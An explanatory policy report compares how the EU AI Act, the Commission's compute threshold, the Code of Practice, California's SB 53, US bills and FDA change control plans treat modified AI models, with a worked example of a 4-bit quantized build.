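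CERRE points to the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a manufacturer reassessing a modified product need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unaffected. This works better for a machine with separate parts than for a language model. Training a model on school maths can make it refuse fewer harmful requests, so the provider can't tell from the subject of the training data which old tests are still valid.

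Planned changes don't count as substantial modifications, so a provider can avoid later assessments by describing many possible changes in the first one. For systems that keep learning after deployment, Article 43(4) expressly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

None of these duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By October 2026, only one of the official technical standards for high-risk systems had been published, and it concerns quality management. Providers therefore have few agreed measures for deciding whether a change has affected compliance.

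### General-purpose models and the one-third threshold

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which include large language models, has applied since August 2025, though providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to impose fines under the chapter since 2 August 2026. All providers must document their models, with some exemptions for open-source ones. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

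Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the rules for a changed model depend on who changes it. If the original provider does, the Commission regards everything that follows from the main training run, including a quantized version, as the same model. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, continue to assess that risk for as long as the model exists.

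Another company that changes the model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the change used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means training it on roughly another five trillion.

A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. The rules allow estimates to be off by up to 30%. The count includes compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even discarded data, but not compute used for evaluations.

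A company above the threshold has to document only its own modification, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company takes on risk-assessment duties. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

#### The case for and against a compute threshold

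A company can calculate its training compute before it starts, so it knows which duties it will have without running any evaluations. The Commission also argues that such a large modification probably involves a lot of new data, which matters for the duties on copyright and on summarising training data. The original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how so much training would change the model's risks. Training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute, so a relative threshold treats large and small models alike.

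The main objection to the threshold is that a small amount of training can change behaviour a great deal. One pass through a few million tokens of everyday instructions is around a millionth of the five trillion in the example, yet in experiments, fine-tuning of this kind made models noticeably more likely to answer harmful requests. Changes to system prompts, filters or the documents a model retrieves may involve no training. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

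These arguments are compatible because they concern different questions. It is reasonable to expect that a model has changed significantly after a third more training, and to ask whoever trained it for documents. But a model may also have changed after less training, so staying below the threshold is no evidence that an old safety evaluation is still valid.

#### Hacker and Holweg's proposal

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe how a compute threshold can leave no one responsible for evaluating a changed model. Suppose a company takes a model with systemic risk and fine-tunes it on hate speech. If the company doesn't count as a provider, it has no duty to evaluate the result, and neither does the original developer, who didn't make the change. The rules for high-risk systems don't apply either, because an ordinary chatbot isn't classed as high-risk.

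They considered requiring full tests after every modification, which would fit the Act's focus on risk but heavily burden small companies. Instead, they propose keeping the one-third threshold and adding "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong. It draws on an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. A company would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the review found major risks.

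A model that looks up documents in an ordinary company archive would normally pass the review, as would one fine-tuned on machinery data. A model might not pass if it draws on the files of a nuclear oversight agency, or if it is fine-tuned on news reports about named people and could therefore start accusing someone of a crime. The original developer would test the base model in general use, and the company that modified it would test the new version in its intended setting. If someone keeps a copy of the base model, investigators can later find out whether a fault came from the base model or the modification.

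The two also argue that a company that substantially modifies a model should count as its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. The company could then be liable for defects, which would give it a reason to test.

The review's weakness is that it depends on foresight. A reviewer would see nothing alarming in a set of school maths problems. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that even minimal fine-tuning can cause unexpected misbehaviour, but a review on paper can't detect it. The review would be more useful for deciding how much to test than whether to test.

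### Relying on an earlier evaluation under the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers the reuse of evaluations more directly. It is voluntary, and its chapter on safety applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it carry out a full risk assessment before releasing a model, and again if they have reason to believe their grounds for accepting its risks no longer hold. They don't need to repeat the parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

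Between full assessments, companies run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at "trigger points" that each company chooses and has to justify. These points can depend on the time since the last check, the amount of further training, the number of users or the tools the model can use. A company could make quantization a trigger point, but the Code's list of examples doesn't mention it.

Signatories also need independent outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes exceptions for companies that have already shown that the model is comparably safe and for those that can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, the comparison is with a model that already complies with the Code, and it rests partly on similar benchmark scores. artificialintelligenceact.eu's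 *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that companies may not have to publish summaries for a model that is "similarly safe or safer".

This exemption resembles an approximate certificate, since a company can reuse some of the work already done on an approved model for one that is close enough to it. But benchmark scores can stay the same while many individual answers change, as happened in the tests of quantized models. The exemption's reliability therefore depends on which behaviours the company compares and how much difference it allows.

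### California's SB 53 and the bills in Congress

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature's main requirement is that a developer publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

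The law does not define "substantially modified". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define "material modification" either, but that phrase refers to changes to the safety framework that large developers must publish. A developer who materially changes the framework has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change.

The transparency report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers, which ZwillGen defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. According to Goodwin, this is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. If a modification makes a model more biased, for example, the developer would normally have no reason to mention it in that summary.

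Three proposals in Congress would go further, but none is law. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

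If developers need approval for each release, the effect of the rule depends on how it defines a new model. Every bug fix might have to wait for the regulator if the definition is strict, but a loose definition could let a developer get approval for one model and gradually replace it with another. Evaluators inside the company with access to the weights and the serving software could reduce this problem by testing each version as engineers produce it.

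### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a way to approve changes to medical software before they happen. Congress gave it explicit authority to do so in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the agency issued final guidance for AI software two years later. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" together with its application to sell a device. The plan has three parts:

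1. A description of the changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method and the results that a new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new application as long as it follows the protocol. The ordinary rules apply to other changes, which may need a new application.

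Suppose a program looks for tumours in lung scans. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it every three months on scans from new hospitals. The new version would have to find at least 92% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans and perform no more than one percentage point worse than the original for any age group. If it failed, the old version would stay in use.

Such a plan amounts to a list of permitted configurations with a test for each, and the manufacturer has to fix the margin in advance, as in equivalence testing. The law also limits one way small changes could add up. Manufacturers can often get a new device cleared by comparing it with an existing one, but if the existing device has been changed under a plan, they must use the version that the FDA originally authorised.

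This approach suits devices with a narrow purpose and answers that experts can check. A general-purpose model has no comparable set of test cases, because its developer doesn't know everything people will use it for.

Even a change that follows its plan can cause harm elsewhere. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, a second uses the estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. But the other two were tuned to the old scores, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

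### A 4-bit build under each rule

Suppose a large developer that has signed the Code of Practice trains a model with 2 · 10²⁶ operations, evaluates it with 16-bit weights and publishes those weights. The developer then starts serving a 4-bit build through its API. Another company has built a CV-sorting tool around the 16-bit model and completed a conformity assessment. To save money, it replaces the model in the tool with its own 4-bit build.

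Quantizing a model takes almost no compute compared with training it. If the software chooses the rounding by running 260,000 tokens of sample text through a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, quantization uses about six billionths of the training compute.

The table also includes a proposal by Ferrara, who argues that an evaluation is valid only for the version tested. Under the proposal, evaluation records would state the precision and configuration, and each quantized build would be retested, including its open-ended answers in several languages.

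| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What triggers it | What it asks for the 4-bit build |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies to CV sorting from December 2027 | Purpose, or an effect on compliance (measured behaviour) | The second company needs a new conformity assessment if the switch was unplanned and affects compliance |
| Commission guidelines, original developer | In force, not binding | Identity, meaning descent from the same training run | The developer updates its documents and continues to assess risk |
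| Commission guidelines, other companies | In force, not binding | Compute | Nothing, since the build is far below the threshold |
| Code of Practice | In force for signatories | Mainly measured behaviour | The developer runs light tests if quantization is a trigger point, and a full assessment if its grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold |
| SB 53 | In force | Compute decides who is covered; "substantially modified" is undefined | The developer publishes a new report if the build counts as substantially modified; the second company has no duty |
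| FDA change control plan | In force, medical devices only | An agreed list of changes, then measured behaviour | If the model were in a medical device, the manufacturer would run the agreed tests or, for an unlisted change, follow the ordinary rules |
| MONITOR Act | Not law | Release of an advanced model | The developer would need approval if the build counted as a new model |
| FRONTIER Act and SAFE AI Act | Not law | Depends on the final text | No settled duty; under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators inside the company could test the build |
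| Hacker and Holweg | Proposal | Compute or foreseeable consequences | The second company reviews what could go wrong |
| Ferrara | Proposal | Identity of the exact build | Someone evaluates the 4-bit build itself |

Hacker and Holweg's list of ways to customise a model ranges from prompts to distillation but omits quantization. Their review could still cover quantization, but the reviewer would have no new training data to examine. In experiments, some 4-bit formats weakened a model's refusals while others did not, and a review alone would be unlikely to reveal whether the company's quantized model had weaker refusals.

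Under most of these rules, the company that changed the model is the first to judge whether the change matters, and an authority may check its decision later. The FDA's rule is the exception among those in force, because the agency reviews the tests and the limits before the manufacturer makes the change. If the second company offered its 4-bit build as an ordinary chatbot instead of a CV-sorting tool, none of the table's rules now in force would require it to test the build.
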